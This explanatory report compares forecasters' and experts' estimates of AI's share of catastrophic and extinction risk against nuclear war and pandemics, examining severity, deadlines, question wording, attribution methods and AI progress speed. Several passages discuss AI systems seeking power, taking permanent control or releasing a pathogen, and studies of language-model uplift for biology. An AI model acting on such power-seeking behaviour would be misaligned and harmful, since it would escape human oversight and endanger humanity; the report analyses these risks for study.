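The ranking changes a great deal with severity and deadline. The XPT's superforecasters put AI first as a cause of human extinction by 2100, but they put nuclear war ahead of AI for extinction by 2030 and for a global catastrophe at every deadline. Wording can change the size of an estimate even more. In one experiment, a new way of asking cut the public's median estimate for human extinction by a factor of 750,000 but hardly changed AI's share of it.

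### From a tenth of humanity to all of it

Hadshar lists the superforecasters' medians for both severities. Dividing each median by the sum of the medians for the named sources gives these shares, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Source, by 2100 | Global catastrophe | Share | Extinction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 27% | 0.38% | 81% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 50% | 0.074% | 16% |
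| All pathogens | 1.8% | 23% | 0.012% | 3% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 1% | 0.0043% | 1% |

For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, nuclear weapons make up half of the named risk and AI about a quarter, only slightly more than pathogens. For extinction, AI makes up four-fifths.

The ranking reverses because the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe about half as likely as a nuclear one, but about ten times as likely to leave almost nobody alive if it happened. By their estimates, AI is therefore about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. One team wrote that nuclear weapons and pathogens could kill most people by striking cities, but that the isolated groups left would be increasingly hard to eradicate. The team's more worried members replied that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has yet thought of.

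Among catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, AI would overtake nuclear weapons as the larger risk at a higher death toll if its catastrophes were more than about twice as likely as nuclear ones to pass that toll. This may happen at a toll well short of extinction. The organisers did not ask about any toll between a tenth of humanity and almost all of it, so nobody knows at what toll the superforecasters would have ranked AI above nuclear weapons.

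The ranking of natural and engineered pandemics also changes with severity. The superforecasters thought natural pathogens were more likely than engineered ones to cause a global catastrophe (1% against 0.8%), but less likely to cause extinction (0.0018% against 0.01%).

In the experts' forecasts, AI is a greater risk than nuclear weapons for both catastrophe and extinction. AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure, while the tournament's experts gave nuclear weapons 8%. The ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk grows with severity, from 1.5 to 1 for a catastrophe to more than 5 to 1 for extinction. The superforecasters' ratio also rises with severity, but they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe.

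Other groups also rated AI catastrophes as unusually lethal, though the groups disagree widely about how often one would end in extinction. According to Hadshar, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an AI failure that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 at 3.99%, and of one that kills more than 95% at 1.9%. They apparently expected about half of all AI catastrophes to kill nearly everyone. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the medians imply that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would be ten times as likely as a nuclear one to cause extinction. The superforecasters' ratio 14 years later was almost exactly the same.

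### Counting a permanent loss of control

The XPT had no question about permanent disempowerment. Including it would raise the estimates for AI and for the total by the same number of points. The superforecasters gave AI 0.38 points out of a total of 1. If they had given another 0.24 points to disempowerment without extinction, AI would have had 0.62 points out of 1.24, exactly half. Anything above 0.24 points would have given AI a majority of the total.

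A broad definition of existential catastrophe also includes a collapse from which survivors never recover. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe. If one in twenty of those catastrophes ended civilisation for good, nuclear risk would rise by 0.2 percentage points and AI's share would fall back to about 43%. Counting all existential catastrophes, rather than only extinction, raises AI's share only if permanent loss of control is much more likely than permanent collapse. Most researchers who study AI risk think it is, but the tournament provides no evidence either way.

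An estimate based on loss of control looks quite different from one based on a death toll. Hadshar describes one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build the relevant systems, then 80% that they will have strong incentives to do so, 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 65% that some deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, for instance by causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplied together, these give about 14%. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%. None of the four steps requires anyone to die, and forecasters could not have entered this 14% under either of the XPT's headings.

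### Why later deadlines favour AI

| Superforecasters' medians | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural hazards other than pathogens | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
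| Extinction from any cause | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AI's share of extinction from any cause | 1% | 10% | 38% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, and that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards were together four times as likely as AI. For extinction by 2050, they thought AI was three times as likely a cause as nuclear war, and for extinction by 2100, five times as likely. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe by each of these dates, but the ratio fell from fifty to one for 2030 to less than two to one for 2100.

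This is because the warheads already exist, while in 2022 an AI capable of killing a tenth of humanity did not. Subtracting each median from the next and dividing by the years between them gives a rough yearly risk for each period. For a nuclear catastrophe, the risk is about 0.06% a year up to 2030, 0.07% a year from then until 2050, and 0.04% a year for the rest of the century, which is close to steady. For an AI catastrophe, the figures are 0.001%, 0.036% and 0.028% a year. The superforecasters expected hardly any danger from AI before 2030 and a fairly constant danger after that. This fits their median date of 2060 for an advanced AI system, allowing for a good chance that it comes earlier.

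Any risk that depends on a future invention will look small next to an existing one when the deadline is close. By the same reasoning, pushing the deadline beyond 2100 should make less difference. In the superforecasters' estimates, the yearly risk of extinction between 2050 and 2100 was about five and a half times as high for AI as for nuclear war. If both rates stayed constant after 2100, the ratio between the two cumulative risks would rise only from 5.1 towards 5.5.

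The AI experts placed a larger share of the risk before 2050 than the superforecasters did. They put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, so more than a third of the risk up to 2100 falls before 2050. For the superforecasters, the share is about a twelfth. In relative terms, the two groups therefore disagree most about 2030, for which the experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters', compared with 8 times for 2100.

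Some people who seem sceptical about AI risk mainly doubt the timing. The clearest case is the sceptics in the institute's later project with 22 participants, whose estimate rose from 0.1% by 2100 to 30% within 1,000 years. The organisers also included milder outcomes in the longer question, so we can't tell from the two estimates how much of the difference comes from the extra 900 years. But the milder outcomes are unlikely to account for all of a 300-fold increase.

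A deadline also leaves out slow extinctions that begin before it but end after it. This matters more for AI than for pandemics and nuclear wars, which kill most of their victims within a few years.

The estimates for 2030 are the most out of date. Participants stopped revising them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their one-in-a-million figure for AI came from people who mostly expected very capable systems decades later. Few people can have much feeling for a probability that small. The AI experts' individual answers for extinction by 2030 ranged over about ten orders of magnitude.

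### Percentages and odds

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people may be unable to distinguish well between 1%, one in a million and one in a billion. As an example, he said a journalist had asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and she had replied that she was an optimist, so perhaps 15%. The XPT's AI experts count as pessimists, but her figure is five times their median estimate.

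Karger's team tested the problem on the public. They recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that finds survey participants, and first asked them for percentages. The median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'.

The same people then answered again, this time by filling in the number X in "a 1-in-X chance". They also saw a list of known probabilities: a fair coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000 over a lifetime, and about 1 newborn in 10 million becomes president of the United States.

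| Public's median, by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| AI's share | 40% | 50% | |

The estimated level of risk fell sharply, but AI's share of it stayed roughly the same. This suggests that a badly worded question can distort the estimates for all sources of risk by a similar factor, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare them.

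These figures are only partly encouraging because they are ratios of medians, and a typical respondent may have divided the risk quite differently. The follow-up also gives reason to doubt that the second set of answers reflects careful thought about AI. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the new lowest number. Someone who gives the lowest number both for extinction from AI and for extinction from any cause has assigned AI 100% of the risk without meaning to. Karger was unsure whether such people were badly miscalibrated or were just trying to say that the risk is very low.

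The experiment also changed both the format and the examples at once, so it cannot show which mattered. Readers debated this under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One thought the odds format alone would explain most of the effect, because people are used to seeing odds for lotteries and percentages for elections, and because one in a thousand sounds larger than 0.1%. Another suspected the examples and proposed a fairer test, in which one group would see rare events as percentages, such as death by lightning at 0.0003%, and the other would see odds for common events, such as rolling a five. The behaviour of the people who chose the lowest number partly supports the second reader.

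Examples can also make an estimate better. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to one in 70,000, much closer to the true answer of around one in 50,000. Her improvement can be checked against the known death rate from stings, but nobody can check whether one in 30 million is a better answer than 2% for AI, and the two figures are far too far apart to settle the question by averaging them.

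By the time of that interview, in 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. If the format lowered all their estimates by the same factor, AI's share would not change, but if it lowered the AI estimate more than the others, AI's share would fall. It could plausibly lower the AI estimate more than those for natural hazards, where people can start from a measured rate and have less reason to follow the wording. If the superforecasters' other medians for 2100 stayed fixed, the AI median would match the one for nuclear war after a fivefold cut, engineered pathogens after a 38-fold cut, and asteroids and other natural hazards after an 88-fold cut. All of these cuts are much smaller than the 600,000-fold drop among the public.

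### Did earlier estimates pull the forecasts up?

Critics of the tournament attribute the experiment's result to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The organisers showed participants a list of earlier AI estimates in which 5% was the most common figure, and the AI experts' medians stayed near it. They argue that if a list of rare events can lower the public's estimates by six orders of magnitude, a list of 5% estimates could keep experts' estimates high.

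An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, replied under the institute's announcement that the size of the effect on the public had surprised the team. The team had thought about many kinds of framing when designing the tournament, but not much about this one. The employee still expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views about these risks and superforecasters are more used to probabilities than the average graduate. The critic accepted this but pointed out that, with an effect of six orders of magnitude, the experts could be a hundred times less suggestible than the public and their figure could still be far too high.

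The superforecasters' estimates are some evidence against strong anchoring. These forecasters had the same list but started at 0.5%, a tenth of its most common entry, and then went lower. They also put the risk from AI much closer to the risk from nuclear war than Ord did. People copying the published numbers would have ended up nearer to his ratio.

Anchoring may even have kept some forecasts down. One participant, who gave AI a 22% chance of causing extinction, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate and did not want to exceed it. This would affect the mean more than the median, because it would lower the highest estimates. Possible anchoring is a good reason to distrust the size of the experts' 3% estimate, but a weaker reason to distrust their ranking of AI above the other sources, since the superforecasters also ranked it first while giving it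 a tenth of the probability.

### A probability or a worry

The kind of question can matter as much as its format. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, more than seven times the median from the institute's graduates. The polling company YouGov instead asks people to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. When another American sample had to pick the single most likely cause, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Someone can put AI at 15% and still pick nuclear war because they think it is even more likely, so a high estimate for AI alone doesn't show how AI ranks against other risks.

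Surveys of AI researchers have the same difficulty, including the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which had the 5% median. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. His refusal points to a problem besides the framing, which is that the median will come from researchers who take the question seriously if those who find it silly don't answer.

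A University College London team took the opposite approach and let respondents answer in their own words. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had recently published AI papers. They invited nearly 100,000 in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

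| Greatest worry about AI | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in public debate. The figure depends somewhat on how they categorized the answers. For example, they filed under disempowerment an answer about humans losing their power as AI systems become more capable, which is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if it is permanent. The last five rows of the table add up to 12%, a generous upper limit on the share of researchers who named an existential risk, since some answers fall under two headings and many worries about control have nothing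 to do with extinction.

The 5% median could still reflect what respondents believe. Someone could reasonably put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 5% and still name faked videos as the greater worry, because they are almost certain to appear at the next election. The open question measures what comes to mind first, which depends on how soon and how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would be. The closed question has the opposite weakness, because it gets a number even from people who may never have considered the matter. The experiment with odds shows how little such a number can mean.

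The open answers also vary with beliefs about future AI. About half of the London team's respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Fewer than one in ten invitees completed the survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that those who did may not be typical.

Neither the 3.4% nor the 5% can be used to estimate AI's share of existential risk, because both questions were only about AI. A researcher who worries most about misinformation may still think AI is more likely than a pandemic to end humanity, and one who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% may think extinction from a pandemic is more likely.

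## Where is a catastrophe counted if AI is only one of its causes?

Suppose someone with little training uses an AI system to help make a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic permanently destroys civilisation. One researcher might call this a biological catastrophe because disease killed the victims, while another might call it an AI catastrophe because the attacker would have failed without the AI. They would attribute different shares of existential risk to AI even though they agree about what happened.

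### Two ways of counting

Immediate-cause counting puts each catastrophe under whatever directly did the damage, so this pandemic is counted under biology. Necessary-factor counting puts a catastrophe under AI if it would not have happened without AI. If the same test is applied to every source, the pandemic is counted under both AI and biology, since it also needed a pathogen.

As an invented example, take 100 equally likely futures, of which 15 end in an existential catastrophe.

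| What happens | Futures | Immediate cause | Necessary factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take permanent control | 6 | AI | AI |
| A pandemic that needed AI's help | 3 | Biology | AI and biology |
| Any other pandemic | 2 | Biology | Biology |
| A nuclear war brought on by competition over AI | 2 | Nuclear weapons | AI and nuclear weapons |
| Something else | 2 | Other | Other |

AI is the immediate cause of 6 of the 15 catastrophes (40%) and a necessary factor in 11 (73%). The other shares are the same under both counts, at 33% for biology, 13% for nuclear weapons and 13% for the rest. The immediate-cause shares sum to 100%, but the necessary-factor shares sum to 133% because five catastrophes appear under two headings.

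AI has the largest share under both counting methods, but when catastrophes are counted by immediate cause, it leads biology by only six to five. It has a majority only when the count includes every catastrophe in which AI is a necessary factor.

The two methods are easy to mix by accident. Someone might attribute to AI all 11 catastrophes it contributed to and leave biology only the two pandemics in which AI made no difference. The shares then sum to 100% again, but AI looks more than five times as dangerous as biology, because the pandemics with both causes count only toward AI. A fairer way to reach 100% is to split each shared catastrophe equally between its two causes. AI then gets 8.5 of the 15, or 57%.

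The XPT's organisers used fractions for a related problem, uncertainty about what happened. Williams explains that if experts saw a 30% chance that a deadly pathogen had escaped from a laboratory, the event would count as 0.3 of a laboratory escape. But an equal split among causes is needed even when everyone knows what happened.

Counting by immediate cause is also ambiguous, because whoever acts may differ from what kills people. In the greenhouse-gas scenario that Vermeer described in Scientific American, the AI acts but people die of heat. Most researchers would presumably count this as an AI catastrophe, not a climate one. If they instead counted strictly by what killed people, and two of the six AI takeovers in the example involved a pathogen, biology would lead AI by seven to four.

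Some catastrophes might have no single immediate cause. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a future in which AI leads to several harms, such as disinformation and more concentrated wealth and power, that make one another worse until they add up to a catastrophe. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to take seriously, so the paper doesn't support raising or lowering AI's share by any particular amount. But a survey with one question per source has no obvious place to count such a future unless its question about AI is broad.

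### What the surveys asked

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers about AI scenarios is the clearest example of necessary-factor counting. It defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition explicitly included catastrophes that AI did not cause directly but that would not have occurred without it.

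Respondents assumed that such a catastrophe had happened and estimated how likely each scenario was to have caused it. Three of the five named scenarios involved AI systems that pursue the wrong goals and leave people with less influence over the future, or none. The fourth was a war between humans in which people deliberately used weapons, possibly nuclear ones, but which would not have become a catastrophe without developments in AI. The fifth was intentional misuse of AI outside such a war.

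The average respondent gave war and misuse between 15% and 18% each, so together they made up about a third of what these researchers counted as AI risk. Counting catastrophes by their immediate cause would move much of that third to nuclear weapons or pathogens. Some misuse would still count as AI risk, since a dictator who used AI to hold power forever might not need any other weapon.

Individual answers varied too much for there to be a standard way to convert a broad estimate into a narrow one. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Counting only immediate causes would remove most of the AI risk estimated by someone who put 70% on war, but almost none of the risk estimated by someone who put nearly everything on hostile AI systems. Most respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (complete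 certainty).

The definition may have been broader than respondents realised. One reader pointed out that it seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI would have prevented it. The survey's creators replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. Under this definition, the example's two pandemics unrelated to AI would also count if a better AI could have stopped them, raising AI's share from 73% to 87%. The definition suits someone who wants to know how much depends on decisions about AI. It is much less useful for comparing AI with pandemics, because almost any disaster could be attributed to the lack of a better AI.

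The XPT is closer to immediate-cause counting, because it had separate questions on AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. But an AI that deliberately releases a pathogen still seems to fit two of these categories. The tournament's narrower questions about biological weapons covered attacks by states and by "non-state actors", defined as individuals, groups or organisations without official ties to a government, and it is unclear whether an AI acting alone would qualify. If the biology experts included pathogen releases by AI in their overall estimate of about 1%, some of that 1% is also AI risk, and the AI experts may already have included the same attacks in their 3%.

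LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, is harder to classify. The institute's account of the ninth wave describes the event in one place as a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and in others as "AI-related". The first phrase suggests that catastrophes are counted by their immediate cause, while the second could cover all 11 of the AI catastrophes in the example, and perhaps more.

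Lists of AI risks often also include catastrophes in which AI is only one cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists six catastrophic risks from AI, including geopolitical risk and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A survey respondent who had just read such a list would probably attribute a larger share of existential risk to AI than one who had been reading about AI escaping human control.

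### Can any catastrophe still be free of AI?

In their written reasons, LEAP respondents disagreed about whether AI can be separated from other causes of catastrophe. Those who attributed more of the total risk to AI thought it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Those who attributed less to AI rejected this and treated the other main dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

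Forecasters with different estimates may disagree less about the future than they appear to. Two people who expected the same 15 catastrophes could answer 40% and 73%, depending on how they counted those with several causes. The AI experts' median of about two-thirds under rapid progress lies between those answers. *Probability of AI caused disaster* reports a 40% estimate that AI would be the cause, given a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, but the middle half of the individual predictions ran from 15% to 75%. Different ways of counting could also explain part of that spread, though probably not all of it.

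The argument from entanglement is weaker than it sounds, because a catastrophe can involve AI without depending on it. By 2050 almost everyone who plans a war or works in a laboratory will probably use AI, much as they use electricity now. If an attacker asks a chatbot for facts that are also in a library, the attack involves AI but might well have happened without it. Almost all catastrophes could therefore come to involve AI, even if only some of them depend on it.

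On the other hand, a danger that predates AI can still depend on it. Nuclear warheads have existed since 1945, but competition over AI could lead somebody to fire them. When asked how a smaller disaster from AI might come about, LEAP respondents most often expected errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. In all of these cases, AI would cause harm through something already dangerous or fragile.

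The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, reaches a similar view. It uses a formula common in national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

AI may raise all three factors by making attackers more capable, adding complexity that hides weaknesses, and leaving less time to respond. Suppose it raises each factor by half. The risk would then be about 3.4 times as large (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). Without AI, about 70% of that risk would disappear, so AI's share is about 70% under necessary-factor counting. Under immediate-cause counting, its share is zero if the weapon is a pathogen or a nuclear warhead.

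### How much does AI add to biological risk?

To apply necessary-factor counting to pandemics, someone has to estimate how many of them would have happened anyway. If AI multiplies the chance of an outbreak by *R*, and never prevents one, the fraction that would not have happened without AI is

1 − 1/*R*.

In the 15-futures example, three of the five pandemics (60%) needed AI. Only two would have happened without it, which amounts to assuming that AI makes such a pandemic 2.5 times as likely.

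Researchers have asked experts for something like *R*. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters about language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, on purpose or by accident. The experts' median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% assuming AI had matched the best of several teams of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving, so *R* is 5.

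Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply a risk of 1.5% for 2028.

Later forecasts cast doubt on that reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey that began after o3 had matched the virologists. Its 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists gave a median probability of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The comparison is rough because the panels were mostly of different kinds and the definitions differed slightly. Still, the condition that was expected to multiply the risk by five had been met, and the typical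 estimate had not changed. Perhaps the earlier experts assumed that an AI able to pass the test would be more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

Some experimental evidence supports that explanation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of summer 2025. Over eight weeks, participants attempted standard laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The models ran without their developers' safety filters, but nobody gave the participants instructions.

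Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Such a small difference could easily be chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the people with language models tended to get further before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

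The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which real attackers would have to do.

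AI helped beginners far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts who lacked AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. AI had evidently improved beginners' knowledge of what to do much more than their ability to do it by hand.

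Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish, five times the true figure. The virologists were furthest off, at 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

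The panel also considered a future trial in which 25% of people with AI finish the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without it. In that case, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They apparently thought a fivefold higher completion rate would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

| Source of the multiplier | *R* | Fraction that needed AI | AI's share of the 15 catastrophes |
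|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task | 1.42 | 30% | 63% |
| Parry and colleagues' panel, if a future trial finds a fivefold gain | 2.3 | 57% | 72% |
| Williams and colleagues' experts, if AI matches the best virologists | 5 | 80% | 80% |

The last column keeps the example's five pandemics and varies only how many of them would not have happened without AI. AI's share is above half in every row, but mainly because the example includes six takeovers and two wars over AI. The biological evidence changes AI's share by 17 points, about half as much as switching between the two ways of counting does.

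None of these multipliers comes from a question about existential catastrophe. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the outbreaks in the two surveys. Causing one would probably also take more skill than a novice has, and Hong and colleagues point to other work in which AI sped up trained researchers. AI's effect on experts, which the trial did not measure, may therefore matter more for AI's share of the risk than its effect on novices.

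The trial's models are also well out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because people are learning to use AI better and newer systems make fewer errors in biological work. Parry's panel expected only slow change, forecasting that 7% of the AI group would finish in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Similar forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on written tests, but they overestimated its practical value in this trial. Only another laboratory trial with current models would show whether they are now underestimating or overestimating it.

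### Risks that AI could reduce

The formula 1 − 1/*R* assumes that AI never prevents an outbreak, which is almost certainly false. The Federation of American Scientists notes that in computer security, an AI system that helps an attacker find a weakness can also help a defender repair it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters associate rapid progress with over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate, and with a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Better medicine of that kind would probably also help against a new pathogen, though the forecasts are not about pandemics.

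If AI prevents some pandemics and causes others, the total can stay the same while the causes change. Suppose that without AI there would be five catastrophic pandemics in 100 futures. AI prevents three of them but makes three new ones possible, so the total is still five and *R* equals 1. The formula then gives AI a share of zero, although three of the five pandemics would not have happened without it.

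Safeguards can also remove much of the risk that AI adds. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues estimated a 1.25% yearly risk of a large epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With strong safeguards on AI models and a legal duty for companies to screen orders of synthetic genetic material, their estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%. Some of these measures apply to AI and others to the biotechnology industry, as one would expect if the danger depends on both.

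*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* takes the optimistic view to an extreme by assuming that humanity can no longer go extinct once it has transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world fundamentally. The assumption simplifies a model whose main subject is the value of science. As a forecast, it would rule out the outcome most AI safety researchers worry about, but a weaker version is reasonable. If people keep control of very capable AI, they may be much better at preventing pandemics and wars than they are today.

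### What would happen if AI's dangers were removed?

In the 15-futures example, AI accounts for 40% of existential risk, but making AI safe could reduce the total by much more than 40%. Preventing only the takeovers would avert six catastrophes, while also stopping AI from assisting pandemics and provoking wars would avert 11 in total. The benefits of making AI safe overlap with those of reducing other risks. Eliminating pandemics would avert five catastrophes, but eliminating both pandemics and AI's dangers would avert 13, not 16, because AI assists three of the pandemics.

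Eliminating the risk from AI can reduce total risk by less than AI's share of it, because a world that avoids an AI catastrophe is still exposed to later ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI takes permanent control in the 2040s and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance of some other existential catastrophe later in the century. The total risk is 20% plus 10% of the remaining 80%, or 28%. AI's share by immediate cause is 20 out of 28, or 71%. Without the AI risk, the total would be 10%, a reduction of 64%.

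Suppose also that AI under human control halves the other risks, from 20% without any AI to 10%.

| World | Risk from AI | Risk from everything else | Total | Reduction in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as expected | 20% | 8% | 28% | |
| AI made safe | 0% | 10% | 10% | 64% |
| AI never built | 0% | 20% | 20% | 29% |

Making AI safe reduces total risk by 64%, a little less than AI's share, because other causes would later produce some of the catastrophes that safe AI avoids. Never building AI reduces total risk by only 29%, because it also removes AI's help against other risks. Someone who expects AI to help more than this could conclude that never building it would increase total risk, while still agreeing that AI is the most likely cause of catastrophe.

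The effect of timing is tiny when all the risks are small. For the XPT's superforecasters, who gave AI 0.38% out of a total of 1%, it would be only about 0.002 percentage points. The effect is much larger for pessimists. Someone who sees a 90% chance that AI takes control, and a 20% chance of a later catastrophe if it doesn't, has a total of 92% and an AI share of 98%. That person believes humanity would still face a one in five chance of losing its future if AI were perfectly safe, though the 98% share could give the impression that they think almost nothing else threatens humanity.

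## How does the expected speed of AI progress change the share?

Experts attribute more of the risk of a global catastrophe to AI if they assume that AI will advance quickly. In the ninth wave of LEAP, the median share was about two-thirds assuming rapid progress by 2030 and about 30% assuming slow progress. Nearly all of this difference comes from their estimates of the risk from AI, because they seem to put the risk from everything else at about 5% this century however fast AI improves.

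### The panel and its two scenarios

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier wave of the survey, had responses from 277 experts: 97 policy researchers at think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. It also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. None of the expert categories is specifically for people who study existential risk, though some of the policy researchers may do so. LEAP's shares mostly show how people who know about AI compare it with dangers they may know much less about.

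In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked about disasters that kill over a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The estimates that assume neither scenario come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

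| Median expert's probability of a global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| From AI, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| From AI, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| From any cause, no scenario assumed | | 4.2% | 10% |
| From any cause, rapid progress | | | 15% |

The two-thirds and the 30% are medians of the experts' individual ratios, so half of the experts gave AI at least two-thirds of the risk in the rapid scenario. The experts probably differed widely, though the medians do not show by how much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in LEAP's earlier forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest.

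The experts' median estimate of AI risk is about twelve times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress for 2030, and five times higher for both 2050 and 2100. Between 2050 and 2100, the median rises by 5 percentage points with rapid progress and only 1 point with slow progress. This gap should shrink by the end of the century if slow progress only delayed dangerous AI by a decade or two. The experts may think that slow progress before 2030 would mean slow progress afterwards, or that speed is dangerous in itself.

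Their written reasons support the second explanation. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

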